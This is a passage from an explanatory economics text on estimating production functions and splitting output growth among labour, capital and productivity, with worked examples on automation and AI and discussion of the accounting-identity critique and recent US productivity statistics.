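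The regression will still produce a labour weight, because real staffing always varies somewhat. The estimate is reliable only if that variation comes from a few sources, such as random sick leave that changes hours but not flour purchases, or a one-off wage change after the bakery has ordered its flour.

Their solution is to let purchases of materials depend on staff as well as on capital and productivity. The first stage then only removes ε from output, without estimating either exponent. In the second stage, the economist tries different pairs of exponents to find the one that makes the news uncorrelated with this year's capital and last year's labour. This method allows for hiring and dismissal costs and for lasting differences in wages. These advantages are important for studying automation, since a firm that installs robots may take years to reduce its staff. The price of materials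 must still be the same for every firm, apart from differences the economist can observe.

When output means sales and materials are a third input, these methods also can't identify the effect of materials on output, as Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers showed in *On the Identification of Gross Output Production Functions* (2020). If firms can change their purchases freely and all pay the same price, two firms with the same capital, labour and productivity will buy the same amount of materials, so even unlimited data won't show what an extra tonne adds. Stephen Bond and Måns Söderbom had already made this argument for the Cobb-Douglas case in 2005.

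Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers filled the gap with materials' share of sales, using the same reasoning about profit-maximising firms that connects the labour share to the labour weight. So part of the regression has to rely on the assumptions it seemed to avoid. Ackerberg and colleagues instead recommend using their own method for value added, where materials are not an input. This is easiest to justify if materials are needed in a fixed ratio to output, as when every table takes the same amount of wood.

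### Sales are not quantities

All this assumes that the economist knows how much each firm produces, but most records show only sales revenue. Researchers usually divide revenue by an industry price index, which removes general inflation but not price differences between firms. A furniture maker with a fashionable name may charge 20% more for the same table, and in these data it will look 20% more productive.

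Measuring output by sales also changes the estimated exponents. Suppose a firm has to cut its price by about 1% to sell 4% more units. Its sales then rise in proportion to output to the power of 0.75, so true exponents of 0.65 for labour and 0.35 for capital appear as 0.49 and 0.26. If the firm doubles both inputs, it makes twice as many units, but its sales rise by only 68% because it has to lower its price. This looks like decreasing returns to scale, even though output has doubled.

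The figure of 0.49 is also the labour weight divided by the markup, which is 1.33 for a firm facing this demand. It is therefore the same as labour's share of income, so a regression on sales can have the same markup problem as the accounts. (Some economists have a more basic objection: output and inputs in money are linked by accounting, so a Cobb-Douglas equation might fit them whatever the technology.)

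Automation can look weaker than it is in these data. If new software lets the firm make 20% more tables with the same staff and machines, the firm will have to cut the price by about 4.5% to sell them, so its sales revenue will rise by only 15%. The effect can also be overstated if a firm automates in the same year a rival closes, because the firm may then raise its prices and the increase will look like a benefit of automation.

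Differences in demand also undermine the Olley–Pakes method. A plant may invest heavily because it is productive or because its product has become popular, and the two cases can't be told apart from investment alone. Schrimpf notes that the productivity figures in one study that used this method on sales data may confound productivity with markups.

To compare firms' output, it is best to record each firm's own prices. Counting units isn't always enough, because a hundred cheap chairs are not the same output as a hundred hand-carved ones. Without firm-level prices, the economist needs a model of demand, and the estimated exponents will depend on that model.

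### Three ways to include automation

So far machines have been part of K, like any other capital. To estimate the effect of robots or AI in particular, a researcher has to put them into the equation separately.

**As a separate input.** If R is the value of a firm's robots and K is all its other capital, the equation becomes

ln Y = a + α ln K + γ ln R + β ln L + ω + ε

With γ at 0.03, 50% more robots raise output by about 1.2%. This form uses how many robots each firm has. It assumes that the same percentage increase in robots has the same percentage effect everywhere, and that more robots always raise the marginal product of labour. It also implies that a firm with no robots produces nothing, since Cobb-Douglas multiplies the inputs. Researchers often avoid this by leaving out firms without robots or by using ln(1 + R), but with ln(1 + R) the results depend on whether they measure R in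 pounds or in thousands of pounds.

AI subscriptions are harder to include. Value added excludes spending on them, so the researcher has to add that spending back or use sales as output. If every firm can buy the same service at the same price and change its order each month, these methods can't identify AI's effect on output, as Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers showed for inputs of this kind. A trial that gave randomly chosen firms a discount would help, because those firms would buy more AI for a reason unrelated to their productivity.

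**As a change in productivity.** Here D is 1 for firms that have adopted the technology and 0 for the others:

ln Y = a + θD + α ln K + β ln L + ω + ε

If θ is 0.08, adopters produce about 8% more than other firms with the same capital and labour. Estimating θ requires only a yes-or-no answer from each firm on whether it has adopted robots. But this method treats a firm with one robot like a firm with a thousand, and it assumes that adoption changes neither exponent. If the robots are also counted in K, θ measures only what they add beyond an equal value of ordinary capital. A θ of zero would then mean that robots add as much output as other machines of equal value.

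Firms also choose whether to automate, so simultaneity is a problem here too. If adopters were already 6% more productive than other firms and the technology adds 3%, the gain estimated from θ will be about 9%. Fixed effects remove the initial difference if it was constant over time, but not if adopters were improving anyway.

Ulrich Doraszelski and Jordi Jaumandreu developed a more flexible approach for research spending, in which last year's spending affects this year's productivity. A researcher could treat robot adoption in the same way. Leaving adoption out of the Olley–Pakes method could bias the capital exponent, because the productivity gain from robots would be treated as unexpected even though it came with capital the firm had ordered to achieve it.

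**As a change in the exponents.** If machines take over tasks from people, adopters should have a higher capital exponent and a lower labour weight. With constant returns, the equation can be written per hour of work:

ln(Y/L) = a + θD + (α + δD) ln(K/L) + ω + ε

The capital exponent is α + δ for adopters and α for other firms. This form fits the idea of automation best, but it requires the most information from the data. It assumes that all adopters have the same new exponents, whether they automated one task or fifty. If firms with capital-intensive methods are more likely to adopt, δ will include a difference that existed before adoption. A researcher who uses the Olley–Pakes method also has to estimate the link between investment and productivity separately for adopters, because a change in the capital exponent changes how much a firm wants to invest.

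In this form, the effect of adoption on log output is θ + δ ln(K/L), so it depends on the firm's capital per hour and equals θ only when K/L is 1. Suppose K/L is 1 at a firm with average capital per hour, θ is 0.05 and δ is 0.10. Adoption then raises output by about 5% at that firm and by 13% at a firm with twice as much capital per hour, but lowers it by 2% at a firm with half as much.

The choice between the last two forms can change how much of a rise in output the researcher attributes to productivity. Suppose a warehouse with average capital per hour installs a sorting system. Its capital rises by 30%, its hours fall by 10% and its output rises by 12%. If the exponents stay at 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour, the change in inputs accounts for a 2.4% rise in output, and productivity accounts for a further 9.4%. If adoption changes the exponents to 0.45 and 0.55, the inputs account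 for 6.2% and productivity for 5.5%. The researcher can't tell which is right from one warehouse, and needs a sample of adopters whose capital per hour varies widely for reasons unrelated to their productivity.

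## Whether a good fit reveals technology or only accounting

A regression that measures output and capital in money can be free of all these biases and still reveal nothing about technology. Value added is by definition the sum of wages and profits. Algebra turns this sum into an equation that has the form of a Cobb-Douglas function, with the labour share as the exponent on labour. The regression may therefore fit almost perfectly just because value added equals wages plus profits. The economist E. H. Phelps Brown raised this objection to Douglas's work in 1957. Anwar Shaikh developed it in the 1970s, and Jesus Felipe and John McCombie have worked on it for more than thirty years.

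### The algebra

Let V be value added after adjusting for inflation, w the average hourly wage, and r the profit rate, which is total profit divided by the value of the capital. Then

V = wL + rK

This is true of every firm and country, however they produce things, because profit is whatever remains of value added after wages. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, start from this identity and work out how it changes over time. For small changes,

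ΔV = L Δw + w ΔL + K Δr + r ΔK

Now divide both sides by V and write s for the labour share, wL/V, so that the profit share, rK/V, is 1 − s. With g for a growth rate, this gives

g(V) = s g(w) + (1 − s) g(r) + s g(L) + (1 − s) g(K)

If s is the same every year, adding up the growth rates over time gives logarithms:

ln V = constant + s ln w + (1 − s) ln r + s ln L + (1 − s) ln K

Without the logarithms, this is

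V = [B × w^s × r^(1 − s)] × L^s × K^(1 − s)

where B is a constant. The part in square brackets is where A would be in a Cobb-Douglas function, and the exponents are the income shares. The derivation assumes nothing about technology, competition or returns to scale. It needs only a constant labour share, which can arise simply because firms set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their labour costs. Phelps Brown called the exponent and the share "two sides of the same penny".

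A regression normally includes L and K but not w and r. If the part in brackets varies little between firms, or grows at a steady rate that a time trend can follow, the regression will fit very well and the estimated exponents will be close to the income shares.

The furniture maker, for example, has £100 of capital for each hour of work. It pays £26 an hour and its profit rate is 24%, so its value added is £50 an hour. Suppose two other firms have the same wage and profit rate, but one has half as much capital per hour and the other twice as much:

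| Capital per hour | Value added per hour (wage plus profit) | Cobb-Douglas formula with a capital exponent of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £38 | £36 |
| £100 | £50 | £50 |
| £200 | £74 | £70 |

A regression on the first two columns gives a capital exponent of 0.48, which is the furniture maker's profit share. The R², the fraction of the variation in output that the equation accounts for, is 0.99. But the middle column was calculated by addition alone, so the three firms could be making tables, bread and software, and the regression doesn't show what would happen if one of them bought another machine.

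Herbert Simon calculated that a Cobb-Douglas formula would differ from such a sum by less than 15%, even if capital per worker varied by a factor of 25. For realistic variation, he expected the error to average less than 5%. As a student, Paul Samuelson fitted a simple sum of labour and capital to the 1928 data and got a correlation of 0.97, the same as Cobb and Douglas had with their formula.

### HUMBUG

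Shaikh criticised a 1957 paper by Robert Solow on American growth. Solow calculated each year's productivity growth as the growth of output per worker minus capital's share of income times the growth of capital per worker. He then divided output per worker by the resulting productivity index and compared the result with capital per worker. A Cobb-Douglas curve with a capital exponent of 0.353 fitted almost perfectly.

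In 1974 Shaikh applied the same procedure to an imaginary economy. He kept Solow's profit shares but invented the output and capital figures, choosing them so that the points on a graph spelled HUMBUG. The fit was again almost perfect, with an R² of 0.993, and the capital exponent was 0.34, the same as the average profit share.

The figures in Shaikh's *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, an expanded version of the 1974 note, show why. Between 1915 and 1916, the imaginary output per worker jumps from 0.60 to 0.80 while capital per worker stays at 2.20. Solow's procedure counts the whole jump as productivity growth, and dividing by productivity then removes it, leaving 0.828 in one year and 0.830 in the next. The procedure removes every other movement that capital doesn't explain in the same way. The output that remains follows capital raised to the power of its share, because the procedure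 used that share to calculate productivity.

### Solow's reply

Solow replied that his 1957 calculation was not a test of the production function. A proper test, he said, estimates the exponents by regression, without using the income shares. The function passes if it fits well and the estimated exponents are close to the shares. It failed when Solow ran such a regression on the HUMBUG data, with a steady time trend for productivity. The capital exponent was −0.33 and the R² was 0.005.

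This is a better test, because a production function can fail it. But Solow didn't report the same regression for his own American data. When Felipe and McCombie ran it, the capital exponent was −0.08 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The R² was 0.97, nearly all of it due to the time trend. Felipe and Adams found that adding a time trend also made the capital exponent negative in Cobb and Douglas's data.

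Shaikh objected that no economic theory requires productivity to grow steadily. He fitted a combination of waves to HUMBUG productivity instead of a straight line, and got an R² of 0.82. This fit is less impressive because he used 16 parameters for 38 points, but it shows how much the result depends on the path the economist allows productivity to take.

Shaikh (2005), in *Nonlinear Dynamics and Pseudo-Production Functions*, gives a more convincing demonstration. He simulated an economy in which the best technique at any time requires a fixed amount of capital per worker, so extra machines without extra workers add nothing to output. He then estimated the capital exponent for this economy and for the United States from 1948 to 2000:

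| Data | Profit share | Exponent with a steady time trend | Exponent from yearly changes | Exponent with a chosen productivity path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated economy | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| United States | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

For the last column, Shaikh derived the path of productivity from the growth of wages and profit rates. This brought the R² above 0.999 in both cases, and the exponents matched the profit shares. In the simulated economy, the exponent of 0.16 is wrong as a forecast, because adding only capital does not change output.

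A match between exponents and income shares is weak evidence about technology, since any good stand-in for wages and profit rates would produce one. But the identity doesn't guarantee that an ordinary regression will return the shares, nor does it prove the production function false. If a country had a Cobb-Douglas technology and competitive markets, its accounts would still add up, and the exponents would equal the shares for the reason the textbooks give. An economist couldn't distinguish this country from Shaikh's simulated one by the fit alone.

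### Single processes and firms

Physical data avoid the problem because no accounting rule connects them, as when a bakery counts its loaves, oven hours and staff hours. In 1987 Solow argued that Shaikh's objection, if valid, would also stop an economist from learning a factory's technology from its physical records, a conclusion he found incredible. Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's “Three Denials”*, agree that physical records can reveal the technology and reply that their objection applies only to monetary values.

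Simulations in *The Estimation of Production Functions with Monetary Values* (Felipe, McCombie and Mehta, 2024) support this distinction. Physical quantities gave the true exponents, while money values gave estimates closer to the income shares. For the furniture maker, this could mean an estimated labour weight of 0.52 instead of 0.65. The accounting objection therefore does not apply to the production function for a single process with countable output. Economists still have to deal with simultaneity, and the few studies of such processes cover narrow activities like ploughing, woodworking and moving oil.

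Firms' records are mostly in money, and better statistical methods don't change that. *Production Function Estimation* compares five estimators, including recent ones designed for simultaneity, and concludes that the choice between them matters less than the accounting identity. This seems too strong for individual firms. Olley and Pakes got capital exponents between 0.15 and 0.34 from the same plants, which couldn't happen if the accounts alone determined the exponents. Profit rates also differ widely between firms, so the part in square brackets is far from constant. The exponents may well contain some information about technology, but the fit doesn't show how much. Using firm-level prices solves only part of the problem, because capital is usually still measured in money.

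Adding up a firm's capital causes a separate problem. Two one-ton trucks can carry as much as one two-ton truck if the firm has two drivers, but only half as much if it has one. The number of small trucks that equals a large one therefore depends on the amount of labour, and no single figure for K can represent the fleet. Solow pointed out in 1955 that a single measure of capital exists only if labour doesn't affect how one type of machine substitutes for another, and he doubted that this was often true. D. J. Wilson tested this condition on firms' records in 2009 and rejected it. According to Felipe and McCombie, Wilson found that software was especially labour-saving, while trucks and general-purpose machinery tended to complement labour. A study of automation that combines all three in K therefore averages opposite effects on labour.

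### Whole economies

Physical data don't exist for a whole economy. Even the index of physical production that Cobb and Douglas used combined different goods at 1909 prices. Felipe and McCombie estimate that about 80% of GDP today has no physical measure of output. For example, statisticians usually value government services at what they cost to provide. In the British national accounts, the value added of finance grew at its fastest rate on record in the last quarter of 2008, during the banking crisis.

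Even with perfect physical records, a production function for the whole economy might not exist. If a machine moves from a bakery to a printing works, the economy's total capital and labour stay the same, but its output may change. A formula that contains only the totals can't reflect this, a difficulty known as the aggregation problem. Franklin Fisher worked out when such a formula would be exact. With constant returns, all firms must have the same production function, apart from differences in how efficient their capital is. To add up labour, there must be no specialisation in jobs, and to add up output, every firm must produce the same mix of goods. No real economy comes close to meeting these conditions.

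In *Aggregate production functions and the explanation of wages* (1970; journal version 1971), Fisher used 1,010 computer simulations, each covering 20 years, to investigate why aggregate functions often fit. Every industry had its own Cobb-Douglas function and its own type of machine, and labour moved between industries until its marginal product was the same everywhere. Fisher deliberately violated the conditions for an aggregate function. He then added the machines together using their average rates of return and fitted a single Cobb-Douglas function to the totals.

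In the simulations, the aggregate function fitted well and predicted wages accurately whenever the labour share happened to be roughly constant. Fisher concluded that a constant labour share makes the function appear to work, and that economists were wrong to think the function keeps the share constant. Shaikh later showed that the accounting identity can be used to predict which version of the equation would fit best in each group of simulations. *Production Functions Behaving Badly* (2009) rebuilt and extended the simulations and reached the same conclusion about aggregate functions.

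Fisher and Solow nevertheless worked together, running further simulations with J. R. Kearl in *Aggregate production functions* (1974). They concluded that aggregate functions were too useful to give up but that economists should handle them "gingerly".

### Deriving Cobb-Douglas from many techniques

An industry can have a real Cobb-Douglas relationship even if none of its firms does, as Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955. In a simplified version of his argument, each workshop can make one table a day and needs a fixed number of hours, h, to do it. Some workshops are more efficient than others, and the number of workshops that need h hours or fewer is K × h², where K measures the size of the industry.

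A workshop operates only if the price of a table covers its wages, so all workshops that need up to some number of hours, z, are open. Total output and total hours are

Y = K × z²

L = (2/3) × K × z³

Solving the second equation for z and putting the result into the first gives

Y = 1.31 × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

No workshop can replace people with machines, yet the industry has a labour weight of 2/3. If the industry cuts its hours by 10%, its output falls by only 6.8%, because the least efficient workshops close first. This is a real effect on output, not an accounting illusion. It depends on the squared term, which comes from a Pareto distribution of productivity, where a few workshops are far more efficient than the rest. Houthakker avoided Fisher's strict conditions by assuming that this distribution never changes shape.

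Charles Jones, in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005), applied similar reasoning to a firm choosing between techniques. Each technique has one productivity for capital and another for labour, and its output is limited by whichever input runs out first. Suppose the chance that a technique's capital productivity exceeds x is proportional to 1/x, while for labour it is proportional to 1/x², and the two are independent. The chance that a technique can produce more than y is then proportional to

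(K/y) × (L/y)² = K × L² ÷ y³

If the firm knows N techniques, the best one will typically produce an amount y at which N times this chance is about 1. So y is proportional to N^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), which is again a Cobb-Douglas function. This result holds only when the firm has time to switch techniques; until then, it gains little from adding machines without adding workers.

These derivations justify an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function only under particular assumptions. *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change* shows that even slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn his result. The derivations also don't validate any particular estimate, since a regression could fit just as well in an economy where neither derivation applies.

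### Forecasting from a good fit

Suppose a regression on the value added of delivery firms gives an R² of 0.99, with weights of 0.65 on labour and 0.35 on capital. The firms plan to buy 50% more vans and cut their drivers' hours by 10%. The equation predicts an 8% rise in output. If every van needs a driver, output will instead fall by 10%, because the new vans will stand idle. If the new vans drive themselves, output could rise by 40%. The high R² doesn't help us choose between these forecasts, because it comes from years in which every van had a driver.

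## Splitting a change in output among labour, capital and productivity

Growth accounting splits a known change in output among labour, capital and productivity. For example, a delivery firm that has bought vans and cut its drivers' hours can use it to estimate how much of the change in its output came from the vans. The economist takes the weights from income shares, cost shares or a regression, multiplies each input's growth by its weight, and subtracts the results from output growth. The remainder is counted as productivity growth. This calculation has no goodness of fit to check, so the reliability of the split depends on the weights and on how well the firm measures its inputs.

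### Solow's formula and his result for the United States

Comparing the Cobb-Douglas function at two dates gives

output growth = β × labour growth + α × capital growth + residual

Growth here means the change in the logarithm, so the parts add up exactly. The residual is the growth of A, total factor productivity. With constant returns, we can subtract labour growth from both sides:

growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + residual

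Economists call a rise in capital per hour capital deepening.

In the 1957 paper that Shaikh later criticised, Solow applied this method to the American private economy outside farming from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour rose from $0.623 to $1.275 in constant prices, while the productivity index rose from 1 to 1.809. Solow divided $1.275 by 1.809 to find that an hour of work would have produced $0.705 in 1949 if productivity had not improved. On this calculation, extra capital per hour accounted for 8 cents of the 65-cent rise, or about one eighth, and productivity accounted for the rest. Productivity grew by about 1% a year in the first half of the period and 2% in the second.

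Solow's figure of seven eighths depends partly on the order of the calculation. He valued the extra capital at the productivity of 1909. At the productivity of 1949, the same capital would have added 15 cents to output per hour. Using logarithms, which treat the two dates alike, productivity's share is 83%. John Kendrick's longer study of 1961 put it at 80% for 1869 to 1953. Most of the growth in output per hour therefore came from something economists had not measured. Moses Abramovitz, who had reached a similar result in 1956, called it a "measure of our ignorance".

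The theory behind the calculation assumes constant returns to scale, as *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (Jorgenson and Griliches, 1967) states at the outset. If the true exponents sum to 1.1, a firm that expands all its inputs by 10% will appear to have gained almost 1% in productivity just by growing. The accounting identity also implies that, with income shares as weights, the residual equals the weighted growth of wages and profit rates, whatever the technology.

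### A warehouse that buys machines

Suppose a warehouse installs sorting machines. Over two years its output rises by 30%, its hours fall by 10% and its capital rises by 60%. In logarithms, output grows by 0.26, hours by −0.11 and capital by 0.47. With constant returns, three possible labour weights give these results (the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding):

| Labour weight | Contribution of labour | Contribution of capital | Residual | Total |
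|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 0.65 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

All three rows use the same warehouse records and differ only in the labour weight. At a weight of 0.50, capital contributes 90% of the rise in output, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the machines were responsible. At 0.80, capital contributes about a third of the rise, and unexplained productivity contributes an amount nearly equal to the whole rise.

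Rearranging the formula shows where this sensitivity comes from:

residual = output growth − capital growth + β × growth in capital per hour

An error in the labour weight therefore changes the residual by that error multiplied by the growth in capital per hour. If the warehouse had expanded its hours and capital by the same proportion, all three weights would have given the same residual, but its capital per hour rose by 78%. Automation tends to raise capital per hour, so growth accounting is least reliable in the firms where we most want to use it. If the warehouse's true labour weight is 0.65 and the economist uses a labour share of 0.52 that a markup has depressed, the residual drops from 0.17 to 0.09.

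The problem is smaller for a whole economy over one year. American capital per hour rose by 2.3% in 2025, so an error of 0.1 in the weight would change the estimate of that year's productivity growth by 0.23 percentage points. That is still more than a quarter of the official 0.8%.

### Weights that drift

The labour share may well change while a warehouse automates. Suppose it was 0.70 before the machines arrived and 0.60 two years later, and that each share was close to the labour weight at the time. The old weight gives a residual of 0.20 and the new one gives 0.14. Statisticians usually use the average weight, 0.65, which gives a residual of 0.17, and call the result a Törnqvist index.

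The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) describes the official American version. The agency averages each year's share with the previous year's, then links the yearly results in a chain, so a study of forty years never has to apply one year's weight to growth from decades earlier. Averaging doesn't explain why the weights changed, though, and if machines took over people's tasks, the change in weights is itself an effect of automation.

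The agency describes its weights as shares of total cost, but it counts pure profit as a cost of capital, so the weights have the same markup problem as income shares. When capital per hour is rising, this overstates capital's contribution and understates the residual.

### Skills, hours and types of capital

Hours aren't all equally productive. Suppose that of every 100 hours worked in the warehouse before the change, pickers worked 80 at £15 an hour and technicians worked 20 at £30. Afterwards, pickers work 65 hours and technicians 25. Total hours fall by 10%, but weighting the growth in each group's hours by its average share of the wage bill gives a fall in labour input of only about 4%. With a labour weight of 0.65, this correction reduces the residual from 0.17 to 0.13, so about a quarter of the apparent productivity gain came from a more skilled workforce.

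The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same kind of correction by age, education and sex. American businesses shed mostly less skilled workers during the pandemic in 2020, which raised the average quality of labour by 2.8%. Without the correction, productivity growth that year would have looked about 1.7 percentage points higher. The correction assumes that wages reflect what people add to output, so it is too large if technicians earn more only because they bargain better. The agency also removes paid leave from its count of hours and adds off-the-clock work.

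The agency weights 90 types of capital asset by their rental prices, so a pound spent on servers counts for more than a pound spent on buildings. But its first estimate for the latest year uses only six types, one of which covers all business equipment, so it can't show whether a surge in equipment spending went on servers or forklift trucks.

Capital in these figures includes software, research and artistic works, which accounted for 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital input in 2024. Equipment accounted for only 0.5 points.

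Output per hour in American private business outside farming rose by 2.2% in 2025. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the workforce 0.4 and total factor productivity 0.8 (the parts don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding). Total factor productivity therefore accounted for a little over a third of the growth, compared with seven eighths in Solow's estimate. The two shares aren't fully comparable, because Solow didn't correct for skills and his capital figures didn't include software or research.

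Mistakes in any of these measures end up in the residual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in private business in 2024 at 1.3%. It raised the estimate to 1.5% in December 2025, after revising output growth up by 0.1 percentage points and input growth down by 0.2, and to 1.6% in March 2026. The revisions to productivity growth total 0.3 points, as much as the contribution of workforce skills in 2024.

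### How hard people and machines work

American productivity grew by 3.9% in 2021, fell by 1.1% in 2022 and grew by 1.6% in 2023, according to the official figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series. Firms' methods probably don't change enough from year to year to explain these swings. In manufacturing, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that productivity fell in 70 of 86 industries in 2023. Output fell in 64 of them, which suggests that many factories had too little work.

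Idle machines and underused staff still count as inputs, as they did in Cobb and Douglas's slump years, so the residual falls when orders fall and recovers when orders recover. To correct for idle capital, Solow reduced his capital figures each year by the unemployment rate, assuming that the same share of machines and workers was idle.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a more careful adjustment, which Fernald (2012) developed in *A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity*. It accounts for how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. No survey measures effort directly, but firms that need more output quickly tend to lengthen the working week, push people harder and run their machines for longer at the same time. Changes in hours per worker can therefore serve as a guide to changes in effort and machine use. According to OpenBB,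 a data provider that documents the series, the calculation subtracts the contributions of capital, hours and labour quality from output growth, then subtracts the growth in utilisation.

If our warehouse ran its machines for 10% more hours a week and its staff worked 5% harder, its output would rise by about 0.07. Its residual, which was 0.13 after the correction for skills, would fall to 0.06. That is less than the 0.08 we started with at a labour weight of 0.50, so how we measure the inputs can affect the residual as much as the weight we choose.

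The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, updated in August 2026, gives these annual rates for American business:

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% |
| Total factor productivity | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% |
| Utilisation | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% |
| Productivity after the adjustment | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% |

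Over the four quarters together, productivity grew by 1.1% before the adjustment and fell by 0.42% after it. I wouldn't take the fall to mean that American firms became slightly worse at turning inputs into output during an enormous wave of investment in AI. The adjusted rate swung by more than four points within the year, and the adjustment relies on an indirect measure of effort. The quarterly series also leaves out the original method's corrections for imperfect competition and for labour and capital moving between firms, because the data don't allow them.

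*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) gives a steadier picture by covering a longer period, from the start of 2023, and compares it with two earlier periods. Output per hour grew by 2.5% a year in the latest period, up from 1.5% in 2005–2022 but below the 3.3% of 1996–2004. Investment and utilisation together contributed 1.3 percentage points, nearly double their earlier contribution. Adjusted productivity grew by 0.7% a year, compared with 0.5% in 2005–2022 and 2% in 1996–2004. Separate figures for investment and utilisation would help, because new equipment lasts for years but people can't keep working harder indefinitely.

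Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, also found no strong evidence yet of a lasting rise. They add that the signals were similarly mixed early in the 1990s surge.

### Investment that the accounts miss

A new technology can also lower measured productivity while firms are learning to use it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) trace this to intangible investment, such as training staff, redesigning procedures and reorganising work around new equipment. Firms spend hours on this work and gain valuable assets from it, but the accounts mostly leave the investment out of output and the resulting assets out of capital.

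Suppose the warehouse's staff spend 8% of their hours in the first year learning new software and changing how goods move through the building. With a labour weight of 0.65, output falls by about 5%. Recorded hours and capital are unchanged, so the whole fall counts as lower productivity, although the staff are also producing an asset that the accounts don't include.

In the second year everybody returns to normal work, and the new procedures raise output to 4% above its original level, almost 10% more than the year before. Recorded inputs again haven't changed, so all of this growth counts as higher productivity. With complete accounts, the missing asset would have appeared as output in the first year and as capital in the second, and measured productivity wouldn't have changed. The J-curve is named after the shape of the error over time, which dips before it rises.

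The errors in growth disappear in the long run, even if the intangible investment continues. If the warehouse spends the same hours on retraining every year, just enough to replace outdated knowledge, the missing output and the missing capital both stay constant. Reaching that point can take a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite electrification, where factories needed a generation to work out new layouts.

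Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate the missing assets. If investors value a firm at £3 more for every £1 of computers it owns, the extra £2 may represent the cost of installing the computers and the training and procedures that go with them. They applied this idea to software, hardware and research, and estimated that the level of American productivity was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies that the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. They described the effect of AI at the time as "small but growing".

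However, stock prices are an unreliable measure of intangible capital. A firm can also be worth more than its equipment because it has a strong monopoly or because investors are too optimistic, and either could look like intangible capital in these estimates.

Some evidence suggests a similar delay with AI. Fortune (2026) reports that executives perceived larger productivity gains than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue, and that the Federal Reserve attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". But executives may be overestimating the gains. Low productivity growth during heavy investment is as consistent with a technology that never raises productivity as it is with the J-curve. To tell these apart before any gains appear, we would need a direct record of what firms spend on training and reorganisation.

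### Credit for investment that productivity causes

Growth accounting counts the effect of every new machine as capital's contribution, whatever led the firm to buy it. This is a problem if a firm buys machines because its productivity has improved.

Suppose better software raises productivity by 1% across an economy with a fixed number of hours and a capital exponent of 0.35. Each machine now produces more, so firms buy additional machines until another one is no longer worth its rental price. Capital's marginal product is α × Y/K, so if the rental price hasn't changed, capital has to grow as fast as output. Writing K as c × Y, where c is a constant, and putting this into the production function gives

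Y = constant × A^(1/(1 − α)) × L

A 1% rise in productivity therefore raises output by 1/(1 − α)% in the long run, or 1.54% in this case. The first 1% comes directly from the software. This increase leads firms to expand their capital by 1%, which adds 0.35% to output. That leads to further investment, which adds 0.12%, and so on.

An economist splitting up the growth in output afterwards will multiply capital's growth of 1.54% by its weight of 0.35. Capital then contributes 0.54 percentage points and productivity contributes 1 point, so capital accounts for 35% of the growth. On a causal reading, all of the growth is due to the software, because firms wouldn't have bought any of the machines without it.

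We can build this into the formula by measuring capital against output instead of hours:

growth in output per hour = residual ÷ (1 − α) + (α ÷ (1 − α)) × growth in capital per unit of output

Only capital that grows faster than output now counts as a separate contribution. Output per hour at our warehouse rose by 0.37 in logarithms. With a labour weight of 0.65 and no adjustment for skills or effort, the two formulas divide it like this:

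| Measure of capital | Contribution of capital | Contribution of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Capital per unit of output | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Both rows are arithmetically correct. Capital is the larger contributor in one and productivity in the other.

With a capital exponent of one third, Solow's productivity growth of 0.59 in logarithms becomes 0.89, which exceeds the 0.72 rise in output per hour. Output per hour rose by less than productivity alone would have raised it because capital grew more slowly than output.

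The right choice depends on why the firm invested. If the warehouse bought sorting machines because new software had made them worthwhile, the second row is the better description. If it bought them because their price fell or the government offered a grant, the productivity gain didn't cause the investment and the first row is better. The records of output, hours and capital don't contain the reason. (Anthropic, an AI company, has a version of this problem in deciding how much of its faster research to credit to AI tools.)

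The factor of 1/(1 − α) also applies only after capital has fully adjusted, which may take decades, and only if the cost of capital stays the same. If every firm invests at once and interest rates rise, the long-run effect on output will be smaller. The effect is also different for a single firm, because it can hire more people as well as buy more machines.

### The residual as evidence of automation

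Automation can be a good investment even when the residual is low. If the warehouse buys more sorting machines and they add exactly as much output as the capital exponent implies, the whole gain is counted as capital's contribution and the residual is zero.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that the gains from AI will be modest, partly because people have to check its work. As evidence, Frey cites a San Francisco Fed figure of 0.2% for labour productivity after removing the effect of running people and machines harder. But the series behind that figure measures total factor productivity, which also excludes the effect of extra capital. If AI has raised output through purchases of servers and software, the 0.2% leaves out much of its effect. Frey may still be right that the need for checking limits the gains.

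Headline figures for output per hour have the opposite weakness, because they include the effect of extra capital without separating it from other causes. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported an annualised rise of 3.6% and noted that the official release gave no further detail on what drove the change.

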